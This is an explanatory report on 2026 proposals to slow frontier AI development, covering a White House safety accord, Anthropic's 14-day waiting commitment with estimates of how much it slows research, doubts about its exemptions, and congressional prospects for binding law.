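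Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026).

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down might be acting as a cartel. Amodei asked for an exemption, while Altman said companies could start without one. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks. The pause delayed one model but did not restrict the search for better algorithms.

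On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these layers restricts algorithmic research. The companies choose their own auditors and tests. Trump called the accord morally binding, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

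### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic made the first commitment that restricts research itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

We can estimate how much this would slow research. Suppose better models keep arriving and double the pace of research every T days. A company that must wait d days before using each new model works at the pace it would otherwise have reached d days earlier, which is 2^(−d/T) times its full pace.

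| Waiting period | If the pace doubles every year | If the pace doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% slower | 10% slower |
| 60 days | 11% slower | 37% slower |
| 90 days | 16% slower | 50% slower |

The 14-day wait would have little effect at Anthropic's recent rate of acceleration. It would matter more if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, which Amodei wants to prevent, but even then it would be short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which six more generations of models lead to a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with about a year and a half for six 90-day waits.

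Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) notes that the promise exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The exemption could be large, since training on human ratings was safety research that also made models far more useful. Anthropic says it has also delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January, but nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule.

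Amodei's most ambitious proposal is for a government agency to block the training or internal use of models too capable for their developer's safeguards. Better algorithms would not weaken a capability threshold the way they weaken a compute threshold. But an agency can fully test a model only after somebody has trained it, and it has to know which developers to test. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have large AI revenues or research budgets, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). A small group with a much better algorithm would be exempt. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project raise the more basic objection that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might be.

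Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports criticisms of CEO Dario Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the nonprofit LawAI agrees with much of the plan but doubts Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have done none of what Amodei describes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until federal rules exist.

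Trump opposes binding rules and could veto any of these laws. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress, so a strong law would need substantial Republican support.
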